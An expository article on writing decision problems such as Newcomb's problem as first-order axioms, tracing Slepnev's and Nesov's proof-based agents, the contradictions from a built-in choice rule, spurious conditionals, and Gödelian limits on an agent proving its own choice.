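# Writing a decision problem as first-order axioms about an agent and its world

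## What it means to write a decision problem as axioms

A decision problem consists of an agent, the actions open to it and a payoff for each action. Solving it means finding the action with the best payoff. One can write such a problem as axioms in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. Some axioms describe what the agent does, and others describe what it receives. The hope is to prove from them which action is best. Most of the work on this idea appeared between 2010 and 2015, first in posts by Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong and later also in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

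The motive for writing a decision problem as axioms is precision. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask for an exact procedure that takes the description of a problem and returns the best available decision. They do not expect anyone to run it, but having it would show that somebody understands what "best decision" means. A simple procedure would be to work out what would happen if the agent took each action, then pick the action with the best outcome. But if the agent and its environment are both deterministic, it is unclear what "would happen" means for most of these actions, because the agent will take exactly one of them and the others never occur.

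### Newcomb's problem as a pair of programs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) reduced a decision problem to two computer programs. agent() returns a whole number that stands for an action, and world() calls agent() and returns a whole number that stands for a payoff. Since agent() has access to the source code of both programs, the setting has no uncertainty. The task is to write agent() so that world() returns as high a number as possible, for many different worlds that are not known in advance.

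His example was Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment devised by the physicist William Newcomb. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, and Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's own summary. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the being has predicted that you will take only the second box, and nothing if it has predicted that you will take both. The being makes its prediction before you choose. People who take only the second box almost certainly get the million, which is an argument for doing so. But the million is already either in the box or not, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the second alone. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine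 with a solution, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen believed the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four more argued that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a logical contradiction.

In code, with action 1 for taking only the second box and action 2 for taking both, the problem looks like this:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
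    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

If agent() returns 1, the second box holds 1,000,000 and world() returns that amount. If agent() returns 2, the second box is empty and world() returns 1,000. The first call to agent() represents the prediction and the second represents the choice. A deterministic program without inputs returns the same number both times, so the prediction is always right. The two payoffs that require a wrong prediction, 1,001,000 for taking both boxes and 0 for taking one, cannot occur.

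Nesov (2010) pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that world() has no parameter. Replacing its two calls to agent() with the code of agent() would give a program with one fixed output and no control variable. Yet the payoff clearly seems to depend on what the agent does, and any formal treatment has to recover that dependence.

### The same problem in first-order logic

The idea also works without programs. In the comments on Slepnev's post, Nesov remarked that a logical theory could define the payoff just as well, and another commenter wrote out a version of Newcomb's problem with two constants and a few axioms. Reading these axioms requires some basic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) divides a typical logic into a formal language, a deductive system that governs proofs, and a semantics that governs truth.

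The language consists of symbols and a grammar for combining them. Constants are symbols that name particular objects. The constants here are the numerals and two others, A for the action the agent actually takes and U for the payoff the world actually gives. A names one definite number, unlike a variable, even if someone reading the axioms cannot tell which. The language also has the identity sign, the connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ⇒ ("if … then"), and quantifiers for "all" and "some". "A = 1" and "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000" are both sentences of this language.

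Axioms are the sentences one starts from. In a full treatment, one group of axioms would transcribe the program agent() into arithmetic and so define A, while another would do the same for world() and U. The commenter's version is much shorter. With the labels matched to the code above, its world axioms are:

(Ax1) A = 1 ∨ A = 2

(Ax2) (A = 1 ∧ U = 1,000,000) ∨ (A = 2 ∧ U = 1,000)

To these one adds the plain arithmetical facts that 1 ≠ 2 and so on. (Strictly, Ax1 is redundant, since it follows from Ax2.)

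A proof is a finite series of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Here is one:

1. Suppose A = 2.
2. Then A = 1 is false, since 1 ≠ 2, and the first half of Ax2 is false with it.
3. So the second half of Ax2 holds, and U = 1,000.
4. Withdraw the supposition and keep the result: A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000.

The same steps with the halves swapped yield A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000. The "Fantasy Rule", as Douglas Hofstadter calls it, lets one suppose something, reason from that supposition and conclude a conditional. The commenter proposed this rule as the logical counterpart of the word "could". The axioms and everything provable from them make up a theory, which here contains both conditionals but neither "A = 1" nor "A = 2".

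We can show that "A = 1" has no proof by finding a model in which it is false. A model is a collection of objects, together with a choice of which object each constant names, that makes all the axioms true. If the objects are the whole numbers and every numeral names its usual number, there are two possible models. In one, A is 1 and U is 1,000,000, and in the other, A is 2 and U is 1,000. Deductions in first-order logic preserve truth, so anything provable from the axioms holds in every model. Since "A = 1" is false in the second model, it has no proof. Conversely, any statement that holds in every model has a proof.

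A theory is consistent if no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. By the two facts just given, a first-order theory is consistent exactly when it has a model. Ax1 and Ax2 have two models, so the description of the payoffs alone is consistent, even with a predictor that never errs. This partly answers the readers who suspected Newcomb's conditions of contradicting themselves. The contradiction in the commenter's full proposal came from adding a third axiom, which made the agent a maximiser of its payoff.

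Soundness of a theory is a stronger condition than consistency. A sound theory proves only true statements about the numbers and programs it describes. Suppose the program agent() only returns 2, and someone adds "A = 1" to the axioms above. The enlarged theory is consistent because the first of the two models satisfies it, but it is unsound because the program returns 2.

### What follows from a false premise

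The sign ⇒ is weaker than the English "if". Logicians read "P ⇒ Q" as the material conditional, "not P, or Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false the conditional is true whatever Q happens to be, and logicians then call it vacuously true. Let the agent take one box. Then:

Since A = 1, A ≠ 2 is true, so both "A ≠ 2 ∨ U = 5" and "A ≠ 2 ∨ U = 1,000,000,000" are true.

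But these are just "A = 2 ⇒ U = 5" and "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000" written out. Nobody would accept the English sentence "if you had taken both boxes, you would have got a billion", yet as a material conditional it is true of every agent that takes one box.

Even the correct conditional about an untaken action is vacuous. Nesov noted that when an agent compares "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000" with "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000", one of the two must be vacuous, because the agent takes only one of the actions. If the agent takes one box, "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000" is true only because A = 2 is false, and the conditional with the billion is true for the same reason. Truth therefore cannot distinguish useful statements about an untaken action from absurd ones.

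Provability can sometimes distinguish between conditionals that begin "A = 2 ⇒". From Ax1 and Ax2 we can prove "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000" but not "A = 2 ⇒ U = 5", which is false in the model where A is 2. Once "A = 1" is provable, that model is ruled out and every conditional that begins "A = 2 ⇒" becomes a theorem, so provability no longer distinguishes between them.

This follows from the principle of explosion, which says that a contradiction implies every sentence. Suppose we have both "A = 2" and "A ≠ 2". The first gives "A = 2 ∨ U = 5", because an "or" needs only one true half. The second rules out the left half, leaving "U = 5". The same argument works for any other sentence in place of "U = 5". Now suppose "A ≠ 2" is a theorem. Assuming A = 2 contradicts it, so "U = 5" follows from that assumption, which proves "A = 2 ⇒ U = 5".

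Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives an example in which this leads to a bad recommendation. An agent has the actions High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its program returns Low. A procedure for finding the agent's best action starts from the highest payoff and searches, action by action, for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that the action leads to that payoff. If the procedure checks Med before High, it finds a valid proof that Med leads to 3, because the agent provably does not take Med. It therefore recommends Med, whose payoff is only 2.

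Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. Evidential decision theory, an older approach from philosophy, evaluates an action by the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. The probability of U = 1,000 given A = 2 is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A = 2. If the agent is certain not to take action 2, this is zero divided by zero, so the probability is undefined, whereas in logic every claim about what follows from the untaken action holds. Adding a little artificial uncertainty about the action avoids the division by zero, but Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead. Suppose an agent is almost sure to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset. The best action may therefore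 look worse than the inferior one, although the damage comes from how the agent might come to take the action and has no bearing on the action's merits.

People reason from logically impossible premises, apparently with success. Philosophers call this counterpossible reasoning, and the paper on it mentions the conjecture that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. One can imagine how Internet encryption would fail if P equaled NP, and the thought seems to stay reasonable even after a proof that they differ. Formal logic doesn't separate reasonable consequences from unreasonable ones here, because a refuted premise implies every statement. A deterministic agent takes only one action, so what can anyone learn from axioms about the actions it does not take? Slepnev proposed that conditionals about those actions stay informative as long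 as the agent, which searches for proofs of them, has no proof of which premises are false.

### Four tests for a set of axioms

Any set of axioms for a decision problem must have a model. Otherwise the theory is inconsistent and every sentence is a theorem, including "A = 1", "A = 2" and every claim about the payoff. A short list of axioms is easy to check by assigning a number to each constant and seeing whether all the axioms are true.

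The proposal must also single out an action. Ax1 and Ax2 alone do not, since they leave one model for each action. Singling one out requires either a further axiom or a choice rule that someone applies, from outside the theory, to the conditionals it proves.

The axioms must also lead to a good decision. Adding "A = 2" to Ax1 and Ax2 gives a consistent theory that settles the decision, but the agent gets 1,000 when it could have had 1,000,000. Slepnev suggested a test that does not depend on the agent's own reasoning, which is to put different versions of agent() into the same world() and compare what world() returns. He restricted it to worlds that respond only to the agent's output, because a world that reads the source code could penalise any program it singled out. An agent with true beliefs can still do badly on this test. One commenter imagined a world that returns 1,000 for action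 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent whose mathematical judgement gives 99% probability to "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1" and to "A = 2 ⇒ U = 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both statements turn out to be true.

Finally, whoever writes the axioms must not put the answer in by hand. Adding "A = 1" as an axiom would pass the other three tests on Newcomb's problem, but it would be useless as a method because someone would have to solve the problem before writing it. The answer can also be built in less obviously, through the way the payoff is written. Nesov considered a version in which the predictor is a separate program, agent2(), that computes the same output as agent() without resembling it, while the agent's action enters the world program as an explicit parameter. Anyone who treats that parameter as the agent's only influence will hold the contents of the second box fixed, find that taking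 both boxes always pays 1,000 more, and receive only 1,000. The way the dependence of payoff on action was written has already determined this wrong choice. Nesov concluded that the problem statement should not include the dependence at all, and that the agent should have to reconstruct it.

By that standard even Ax2 is suspect, because it lists the payoff of each action outright. Nesov objected in the comments on Slepnev's post that most of the work of deciding is finding such statements from definitions of A and U where they are not explicit. The commenter replied that Ax2 could stand for the stored result of a long chain of reasoning. That defence is fair for a worked example, provided someone can supply the reasoning.

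## Writing the choice rule as an axiom, and the contradiction that follows

Ax1 and Ax2 leave both actions open. To close the gap, the commenter who wrote them added the choice rule as a third axiom, so that the theory itself would prove what the agent does:

(Ax3) For all a1, a2, w1, w2: ((A = a1 ⇒ U = w1) ∧ (A = a2 ⇒ U = w2) ∧ w1 > w2) ⇒ ¬(A = a2)

The variables a1 and a2 stand for actions, and w1 and w2 for payoffs. Under the axiom, if a1 leads to w1, a2 leads to w2, and w1 is larger than w2, then the agent does not take a2. The axiom only rules out actions that have a lower payoff than another action, without naming a best one. If exactly one action remains, Ax1 implies that the agent takes it.

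On Newcomb's problem this seems to work:

1. A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000, from Ax2.
2. A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000, from Ax2.
3. In Ax3, put 1 for a1, 2 for a2, 1,000,000 for w1 and 1,000 for w2. Lines 1 and 2 give the first two premises and arithmetic gives the third, so A ≠ 2.
4. A = 1, from line 3 and Ax1.

The agent takes one box, as it should. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the commenter argued that this derivation is free of contradictions because the system never derives A = 2, only A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000, which is true. That describes the four lines fairly, but a theory contains everything that follows from its axioms, so the derivation can continue past line 4.

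### The contradiction

Nesov's reply continued it. Line 3 refutes A = 2, so any conditional that starts from A = 2 is now provable, including one with an absurdly high payoff:

5. A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000, from line 3.
6. In Ax3, put 2 for a1, 1 for a2, 1,000,000,000 for w1 and 1,000,000 for w2. Lines 5 and 1 give the first two premises, so A ≠ 1.

Line 6 contradicts line 4.

Nesov's first attempt used a payoff of 0 instead of a billion, and the commenter rightly objected that this proves nothing new. From "A = 2 ⇒ U = 0" and line 1, Ax3 yields only A ≠ 2 again. A vacuous conditional about the untaken action leads to a contradiction only if its payoff exceeds what the agent really gets. Since a vacuous conditional holds for any payoff, Nesov replaced the 0 with a billion.

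The absurd claim here follows from the correct decision. Once the theory proves that the agent takes one box, claims like line 5 become provable, and Ax3 then rules out taking one box, the action just selected.

### Ax3 fails without any world axioms

One might blame Ax2 for this, or Newcomb's odd predictor. Neither is at fault. Delete Ax1 and Ax2, keep Ax3 and ordinary arithmetic, and let A and U be whatever numbers they are. Then choose values for the four variables as follows:

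- For a2 take A itself, and for w2 take U. The second premise becomes "A = A ⇒ U = U", which is true by logic alone.
- For a1 take any other number, say A + 1. The first premise becomes "A = A + 1 ⇒ U = w1". Its "if" part is false, so it holds for every w1.
- For w1 take U + 1, which is larger than U.

All three premises hold, and Ax3 concludes that A ≠ A.

The argument uses only two facts, that some number differs from A and that some number exceeds U. Ax3 therefore contradicts arithmetic for every world program and every set of payoffs. This is true even for an agent with a single action, because a1 ranges over all numbers. For an agent that has no action 7, "A = 7 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000" is still true. Limiting a1 and a2 to the available actions would remove the contradiction only for an agent with a single action, which has nothing to decide.

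Ax3 sounds harmless in English because "leads to" suggests a claim about the payoff an untaken action would have had. It was meant to require that no alternative would have had a higher payoff. With material conditionals, it instead requires that no true conditional assigns a higher payoff to any alternative, which no agent can satisfy.

### How the fault shows

Suppose someone enters the three axioms into an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, and asks for a proof of "A = 1". The prover can return the four lines above, and nothing in them looks wrong. The fault appears only when the user also asks for a proof of "A = 2", which follows from line 6 and Ax1. If an agent ran this search and took the first action it could prove, the order of the search would determine its behaviour, or as Nesov put it, "a contradiction and a decision to do whatever" would.

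A more general check is to search for a proof of something absurd, such as 0 = 1, since contradictory axioms prove every formula. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes the underlying principle from Nagel and Newman's *Gödel's Proof*, that axioms are consistent if at least one formula has no proof. Finding a proof of 0 = 1 shows that the axioms are contradictory. If the search stops without finding one, they may still be contradictory, because the proof may be longer than the search allowed.

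For that, one needs a model, and a program called a model finder looks for one directly. Here the search is short enough to do by hand. Over the whole numbers, Ax1 and Ax2 have two models, so only these two can satisfy all three axioms:

- With A = 2 and U = 1,000, Ax3 fails because "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000" is true and a million is more than a thousand. This is the model that the choice rule was meant to remove.
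- With A = 1 and U = 1,000,000, Ax3 fails because "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000" is true too.

No model remains.

A program that tries only small finite collections of objects can give a misleading result. If the collection contains no number above 1,000,000, Ax3 does not rule out the one-boxing model, and the program will report that the axioms are consistent. If we add the numeral 1,000,000,000 and the fact that it exceeds 1,000,000, no collection of any size yields a model.

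### Restricting the payoffs

We could repair Ax3 by adding a premise that requires w1 and w2 to come from a fixed list, here 1,000 and 1,000,000. This excludes the billion, and the assignment A = 1, U = 1,000,000 then makes all the axioms true, so the theory is consistent. The other assignment still fails, so the theory proves A = 1.

This looks like success until one works out what the restricted axiom says. Take the possible values of a2 in turn:

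- If a2 is not the action taken, the conclusion "A ≠ a2" is already true and the axiom cannot fail.
- If a2 is the action taken, the second premise holds only when w2 is U. Setting a1 to the same action forces w1 to be U as well, and U is not larger than itself. Setting a1 to any other action makes the first premise true for every w1 on the list.

Ax3 fails exactly when U, the actual payoff, is on the list and the list contains a larger number. If U is on the list, Ax3 requires only that U be the largest number there, and it does not compare actions.

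Its success then depends on which payoffs are on the list. Someone copying them from Newcomb's story would probably include all four, among them the 1,001,000 that requires a wrong prediction. Ax3 would then require U to be 1,001,000, which Ax2 rules out, so the theory would be contradictory again. If the list is too short, containing only 1,000 for example, both models satisfy Ax3 and the theory no longer determines which action the agent takes.

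The writer therefore has to know the highest attainable payoff in advance. Anyone who knows it can drop Ax3, write "U = 1,000,000" as an axiom, and derive A = 1 from Ax2. In a problem this small, the writer can read the highest payoff from Ax2, which lists both. When the payoff comes from a long program, finding the highest attainable payoff is a large part of the decision, and under this repair someone has to do that part by hand.

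Defining the attainable payoffs within the theory doesn't help, at least not with the same conditionals. Suppose we call w attainable when "A = a ⇒ U = w" is true for some action a. Every number then counts as attainable, because the conditional is true for every w when a is the action the agent does not take.

### A second constant for the decision

The commenter considered a different change. Keep A inside the conditionals, but introduce another constant, FinalA, for the actual decision, and let the axiom exclude values of that constant:

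For all a1, a2, w1, w2: ((A = a1 ⇒ U = w1) ∧ (A = a2 ⇒ U = w2) ∧ w1 > w2) ⇒ ¬(FinalA = a2)

Line 3 of the derivation now reads "FinalA ≠ 2", which doesn't refute A = 2, so line 5 no longer follows. If we also require FinalA to be 1 or 2, the theory seems to recommend one box without producing a contradiction.

It is still inconsistent. A has some value in every model, whether or not the theory can prove which, and the action that A does not name has every payoff in that model. Here is what happens in the two models of Ax1 and Ax2:

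| Model | Why FinalA cannot be 1 | Why FinalA cannot be 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, U = 1,000,000 | "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000" is true and beats "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000" | "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000" beats "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000" |
| A = 2, U = 1,000 | "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0" is true, and "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000" beats it | "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000" beats "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000" |

Both rows exclude both values, so no model can accommodate FinalA. The table also gives a proof. By Ax1, one of the two cases holds, and each leads to a contradiction. The theory doesn't have to prove "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000", because the conditional only needs to be true in the case under consideration.

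Removing the requirement that FinalA be 1 or 2 restores consistency only if we also limit a1 and a2 to those two actions. FinalA can then be 3, for example, so the axioms have models again, but they imply only one thing about the agent's decision, that it takes neither of the available actions.

The commenter also questioned why the world's axiom, Ax2, makes the payoff in this version depend on A rather than FinalA. If FinalA is the agent's actual decision, the predictor and the boxes ought to respond to it. No axiom connects the two constants, so even a consistent version could select one box while Ax2 gives the payoff for two. Adding "FinalA = A" would connect them, but it would also turn the new axiom back into Ax3.

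### Provable instead of true

Ax3 accepts every true conditional. A natural alternative is to accept only provable ones, since provability separates the sensible conditionals from the absurd ones as long as the theory doesn't settle which action the agent takes.

Write T for a theory that contains arithmetic, Ax1, Ax2 and the following axiom:

(Ax3′) For all a1, a2, w1, w2: if T proves "A = a1 ⇒ U = w1", T proves "A = a2 ⇒ U = w2", and w1 > w2, then A ≠ a2.

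The axiom refers to the theory that contains it, but this circle is harmless. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a theory of arithmetic can express statements about proofs, including proofs in that same theory. The trouble comes from what T can then derive:

1. T proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000", as before.
2. T contains enough arithmetic to check any given proof, so it also proves that T proves these two conditionals.
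3. By Ax3′, A ≠ 2, and by Ax1, A = 1.
4. Now that "A ≠ 2" is a theorem, "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000" is one too. T can check this proof as well, so T proves that T proves it.
5. By Ax3′ again, A ≠ 1.

The absurd conditional was unprovable only as long as the decision was unprovable. The new axiom depends on what the theory can prove, but it also makes the decision provable in that same theory. The absurd conditional therefore becomes provable too, and the axiom can no longer use provability to rule it out.

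Here too, the contradiction does not depend on the world axioms. Suppose, reasoning inside T, that T is inconsistent. Then T proves every conditional, including two that begin with the agent's actual action, one giving a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of 0. Applied with that action as both a1 and a2, Ax3′ implies that the agent does not take the action it takes. This is a contradiction, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with this much arithmetic, and with axioms that a program could list, cannot prove its own consistency. T is therefore inconsistent.

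Slepnev described the same obstacle for programs in the comments on his post, while discussing games between copies of his agent. He wrote that for the agent to prove it will make a particular choice, it would also have to prove that it won't find another proof of a higher payoff. That amounts to assuming that its own proof checker is consistent. Another participant gave an example in which the agent proves that one action yields 5 and the other yields 2. An onlooker who trusts the proof system can conclude that the agent will take the first action. The agent cannot, because it cannot prove that its system is consistent, and an inconsistent system might also give it a proof that the second action yields 42. Ax3′ gives the agent the onlooker's conclusion as an axiom. This argument does not apply to an axiom that refers to proofs in a weaker theory, one without the choice rule.

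### May an agent know that it maximises?

The commenter did not offer the axioms as a complete solution, since the main point was about the word "could". But the third axiom seemed unobjectionable. It just restated the goal of maximising utility, and the commenter saw no reason why an agent could not know this about itself.

The defence fails for Ax3 because nobody can know something false, and the general argument shows that Ax3 is false of every agent, however well it chooses. An agent that takes one box and collects the million violates it, and so does one that takes both. A good agent could know some other statement about itself, perhaps that it compares the payoffs it has proved and takes the action with the highest one. Ax3 sounds similar in English, but it is a claim about material conditionals, not a description of a procedure.

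Nesov's own answer was broader and would also apply to a true description. He replied that the agent can know that it maximises, but cannot use this knowledge while working out how the outcome depends on its decision. The decision has to remain unknown during that work. He added that this hardly limits the agent, since its decision depends on what it finds. An agent that could settle its choice first would have nothing left to find out, and could also make spurious arguments for every alternative.

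That is a stronger claim than the contradiction supports. The derivation rules out only one axiom from which an agent could infer its choice. Another such axiom, "A = 1", plainly causes no contradiction when added to Ax1 and Ax2. Nesov allowed for this when he wrote that an inference system that lets the agent figure out its decision becomes either inconsistent or unpredictable. His remedy was to keep the rules that specify which arguments lead to which actions out of the theory in which the agent looks for those arguments. He said one could still assume Ax3 "externally" to see whether the agent is doing well. Read literally, even that use fails, because arithmetic refutes Ax3 wherever one puts it. An external rule has to refer to the conditionals that the agent has proved. The commenter accepted the contradiction and proposed axioms about all possible agents instead.

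## Keeping the choice rule outside the axioms

Nesov's remedy keeps the choice rule out of the base theory, which contains ordinary arithmetic and the world axioms, Ax1 and Ax2. Whoever reads the theorems applies the rule, which is to find the theorem of the form "A = a ⇒ U = u" with the largest u and take action a. Statements of this form are action-payoff conditionals, which Nesov calls moral arguments.

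Keeping the choice rule outside the axioms works as long as A is a bare constant. The base theory still has the two models of Ax1 and Ax2, so it is consistent, and it proves exactly one payoff for each action. It cannot prove a conditional that gives action 2 a payoff of a billion, because that conditional is false in the model where A is 2. The reader compares a million with a thousand and takes action 1. Since this comparison happens outside the theory, "A ≠ 2" never becomes a theorem, and the derivation that caused the problem with Ax3 cannot continue past its second line.

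The rule also avoids the simpler refutation of Ax3, which put A itself in place of one of the actions. Nesov requires an explicit list of possible actions, here the numerals 1 and 2, which the agent recognises as strings of symbols and knows how to carry out. The symbol A names one of these actions but is not on the list. An agent instructed to "perform A" would first have to find out which action A names. So "A = A ⇒ U = U" doesn't count as an action-payoff conditional, and the rule doesn't use it.

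The base theory does not connect A with the action that the rule selects. We can record the decision afterwards by adding "A = 1" as an axiom, and the result is consistent. But the rule fails if we apply it again, because every conditional that begins "A = 2 ⇒" is now a theorem and there is no largest payoff to find. The rule therefore has to use what the theory proves before we add the decision.

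### When a program defines A

In Slepnev's setting, the decision is in the theory from the start. The agent is a program, and the axioms for A transcribe its code. If the program halts, arithmetic can prove what it returns. This follows from representability, which says that for every program that takes no input and halts, there is a formula w(x) such that arithmetic proves w(n) if the program returns n, and proves ¬w(n) if it returns anything else. Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory than Peano Arithmetic, is strong enough for this.

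A run that halts is a finite series of states, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule. If we code the states as numbers, we can check that one state follows another by a calculation in arithmetic. Writing out these calculations in order gives a proof of what the program returns.

Nesov defines A by the axiom w(A), where w is the formula for agent(). Suppose agent() returns 1. Then:

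1. w(1) and ¬w(2), from the written-out run.
2. w(A), by the definition of A.
3. If A were 2, line 2 would give w(2), which contradicts line 1. So A ≠ 2.
4. A = 1, from line 3 and Ax1.
5. A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000, from line 3.

The theory no longer has a model in which A is 2, and that model was the reason it could not prove that action 2 yields a billion. The theory is still consistent, and it is sound if its axioms describe the two programs correctly. But for every possible payoff, it now proves that if A is 2, the agent receives that payoff.

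In a sense the choice rule is back inside the theory, because agent() contains it as code and w(A) describes that code. Unlike Ax3, w(A) is a true description of a procedure, so it causes no contradiction. But it still makes the agent's action provable, so a rule that uses all the theorems fails.

### What the agent proves before it acts

Nesov therefore distinguished what is provable from what the agent proves. A statement is provable if it has a proof of any length, but an agent eventually has to stop and act. It might stop after a certain number of proof steps, when its time runs out, or as soon as it proves one of a set of statements that count as sufficient. In each case it never reaches some theorems, which may include those that would reveal a contradiction among its premises.

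Benson-Tilsen, who analysed agents of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the same gap formally in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014). (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal, on which Slepnev's agent builds.) One derivation in the paper uses asterisks to mark the steps from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds the proof". These steps are not always valid, because they require a good deal of information about the agent's search order.

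One way to save the choice rule is to apply it only to the conditionals that the agent has proved by the time it stops, and to make the agent stop before it reaches line 5 of the derivation above. The proof of that line includes a written-out run of agent(). If most of that run is a search through proofs, writing it out takes far more space than any proof in the search.

### Slepnev's bounded search

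The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* works along these lines:

1. Go through all proofs up to a fixed maximum length, in a system such as Peano Arithmetic.
2. Whenever one of them proves a statement of the form "agent() == a implies world() == u", store the pair (a, u).
3. At the end, return the action from the pair with the largest u.

The program always halts, since there are only finitely many texts of a given length. Because agent() searches for proofs about its own code without running it, two copies playing against each other in world() cannot fall into the endless loop of mutual simulation that one commenter feared.

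The two proofs needed for Newcomb's problem are short. Each traces world() through one of its two cases, using the places where world() calls agent() but not the code of agent().

Another commenter asked why the agent needs proofs, since it could replace each call to agent() with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and keep the better result. Slepnev conceded that his method adds little for worlds this simple. His method does better in Nesov's version, which has a separate predictor, agent2(). Replacing only the calls to agent() would leave the prediction fixed, whereas a proof search can establish that the two programs agree.

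Slepnev wrote that anyone could implement the algorithm in an ordinary programming language, though he called it completely impractical. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 symbols to check. He was interested in the fact that a deterministic program with full knowledge of its own code can compare several actions even though it will take only one.

### Why it takes one box

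The argument that this agent takes one box depends on what would follow if it took both. We assume that the theory is consistent and that the two short proofs are no longer than the maximum length, N.

1. The agent finds "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000", so the largest payoff it stores is at least a million.
2. Suppose it returns 2 all the same. Then it must have found a proof of "A = 2 ⇒ U = u" for some u of at least a million.
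3. Since the program halts and returns 2, the theory proves A = 2 by representability.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give U = u. But the theory also proves "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000", so U = 1,000 as well. This is a contradiction.
5. The theory is consistent, so the agent doesn't return 2. It returns 1 and gets the million.

Slepnev called the reason this works "very weird". Most of the conditionals that the agent proves have false premises, but the agent acts on the one with the highest payoff and so makes its premise true. *Controlling Constant Programs* describes this as an unusual property of statements about the agent's own decision, which the agent usually cannot infer but can make true or false as it likes. If the agent could prove within the limit that taking both boxes yields a billion, it would take both boxes, and the theory would then prove both that the payoff is a billion and that it is 1,000.

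The argument only rules out conditionals whose promised utility is too high. A false conditional such as "A = 2 ⇒ U = 0" would not lead the agent to take action 2, so nothing would show it to be false. Every conditional about action 2 has a proof of some length, so one commenter who spelled out Slepnev's reasoning went too far in concluding that only the two correct conditionals are provable. But the idea behind that conclusion is right for short proofs. We can join a proof of "A = 2 ⇒ U = 0" with the correct proof that action 2 gives 1,000 to prove A ≠ 2, then add a few lines to prove "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000". If the resulting proof were no longer than N, the agent would find it and take action 2. Proofs of false conditionals about action 2 must therefore have lengths close to N or above it. Any that the agent does find are harmless here, because it has also found the proof that action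 1 gives 1,000,000.

Strictly, only the proof about action 1 has to be within the limit. Line 4 uses the fact that "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000" has a proof, whether or not the agent finds it. But whoever sets the limit doesn't know in advance which action is best, so in practice the limit has to cover both proofs.

### Why the agent cannot use this argument

The agent cannot complete this short piece of reasoning itself, because the step from line 4 to line 5 assumes that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the agent cannot prove that unless the theory is inconsistent. If the agent could complete the reasoning, it would prove A = 1 and therefore A ≠ 2, go on to prove that action 2 yields the billion, and take both boxes. A commenter on Slepnev's post was puzzled that the agent doesn't do this, and then found the answer.

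Let Con be the arithmetical sentence stating that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the theory's axioms. The agent may be able to prove "if Con, then A = 1", but it can't prove A = 1 without that condition. An outside observer who adds Con as an axiom can, and so can predict the agent's choice with a short proof.

"A = 1" is still provable despite Gödel's theorem, because the written-out run proves it without mentioning consistency. The theorem blocks only the short argument. A commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) pointed to papers on a weaker statement, that a theory has no proof of a contradiction in n steps or fewer. For each n, the set theory ZF can prove this about itself, and the length of the proof grows only polynomially with n. So there may be proofs of the agent's action that are much shorter than a full simulation. But no proof of A ≠ 2 can be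 short enough to leave room for the few extra lines that lead to the billion, or the agent would find the extended proof and take action 2.

Without a limit on length, an agent's choice can be unprovable altogether. Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, contain a small example in which someone offers the agent chocolate. A and U are sentences here instead of numbers. A is true if the agent answers "yes", and U is true if it gets the chocolate. The agent answers "yes" exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves "A ⇒ U", and otherwise "no". (Such a definition refers to itself, but a result called the diagonal lemma guarantees that suitable sentences exist.)

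If "yes" earns the chocolate, U is equivalent to A. Then "A ⇒ U" is easy to prove, so the agent says "yes" and gets the chocolate.

Now suppose the agent gets the chocolate exactly when it says "no", so that U is equivalent to ¬A. Then "A ⇒ U" is equivalent to "A ⇒ ¬A", which simplifies to ¬A. The agent therefore says "yes" exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that it says "no". If such a proof existed, the agent would say "yes". Peano Arithmetic would then also prove A, because the proof can be checked within it, and so would be inconsistent. So if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the agent says "no" and again gets the chocolate.

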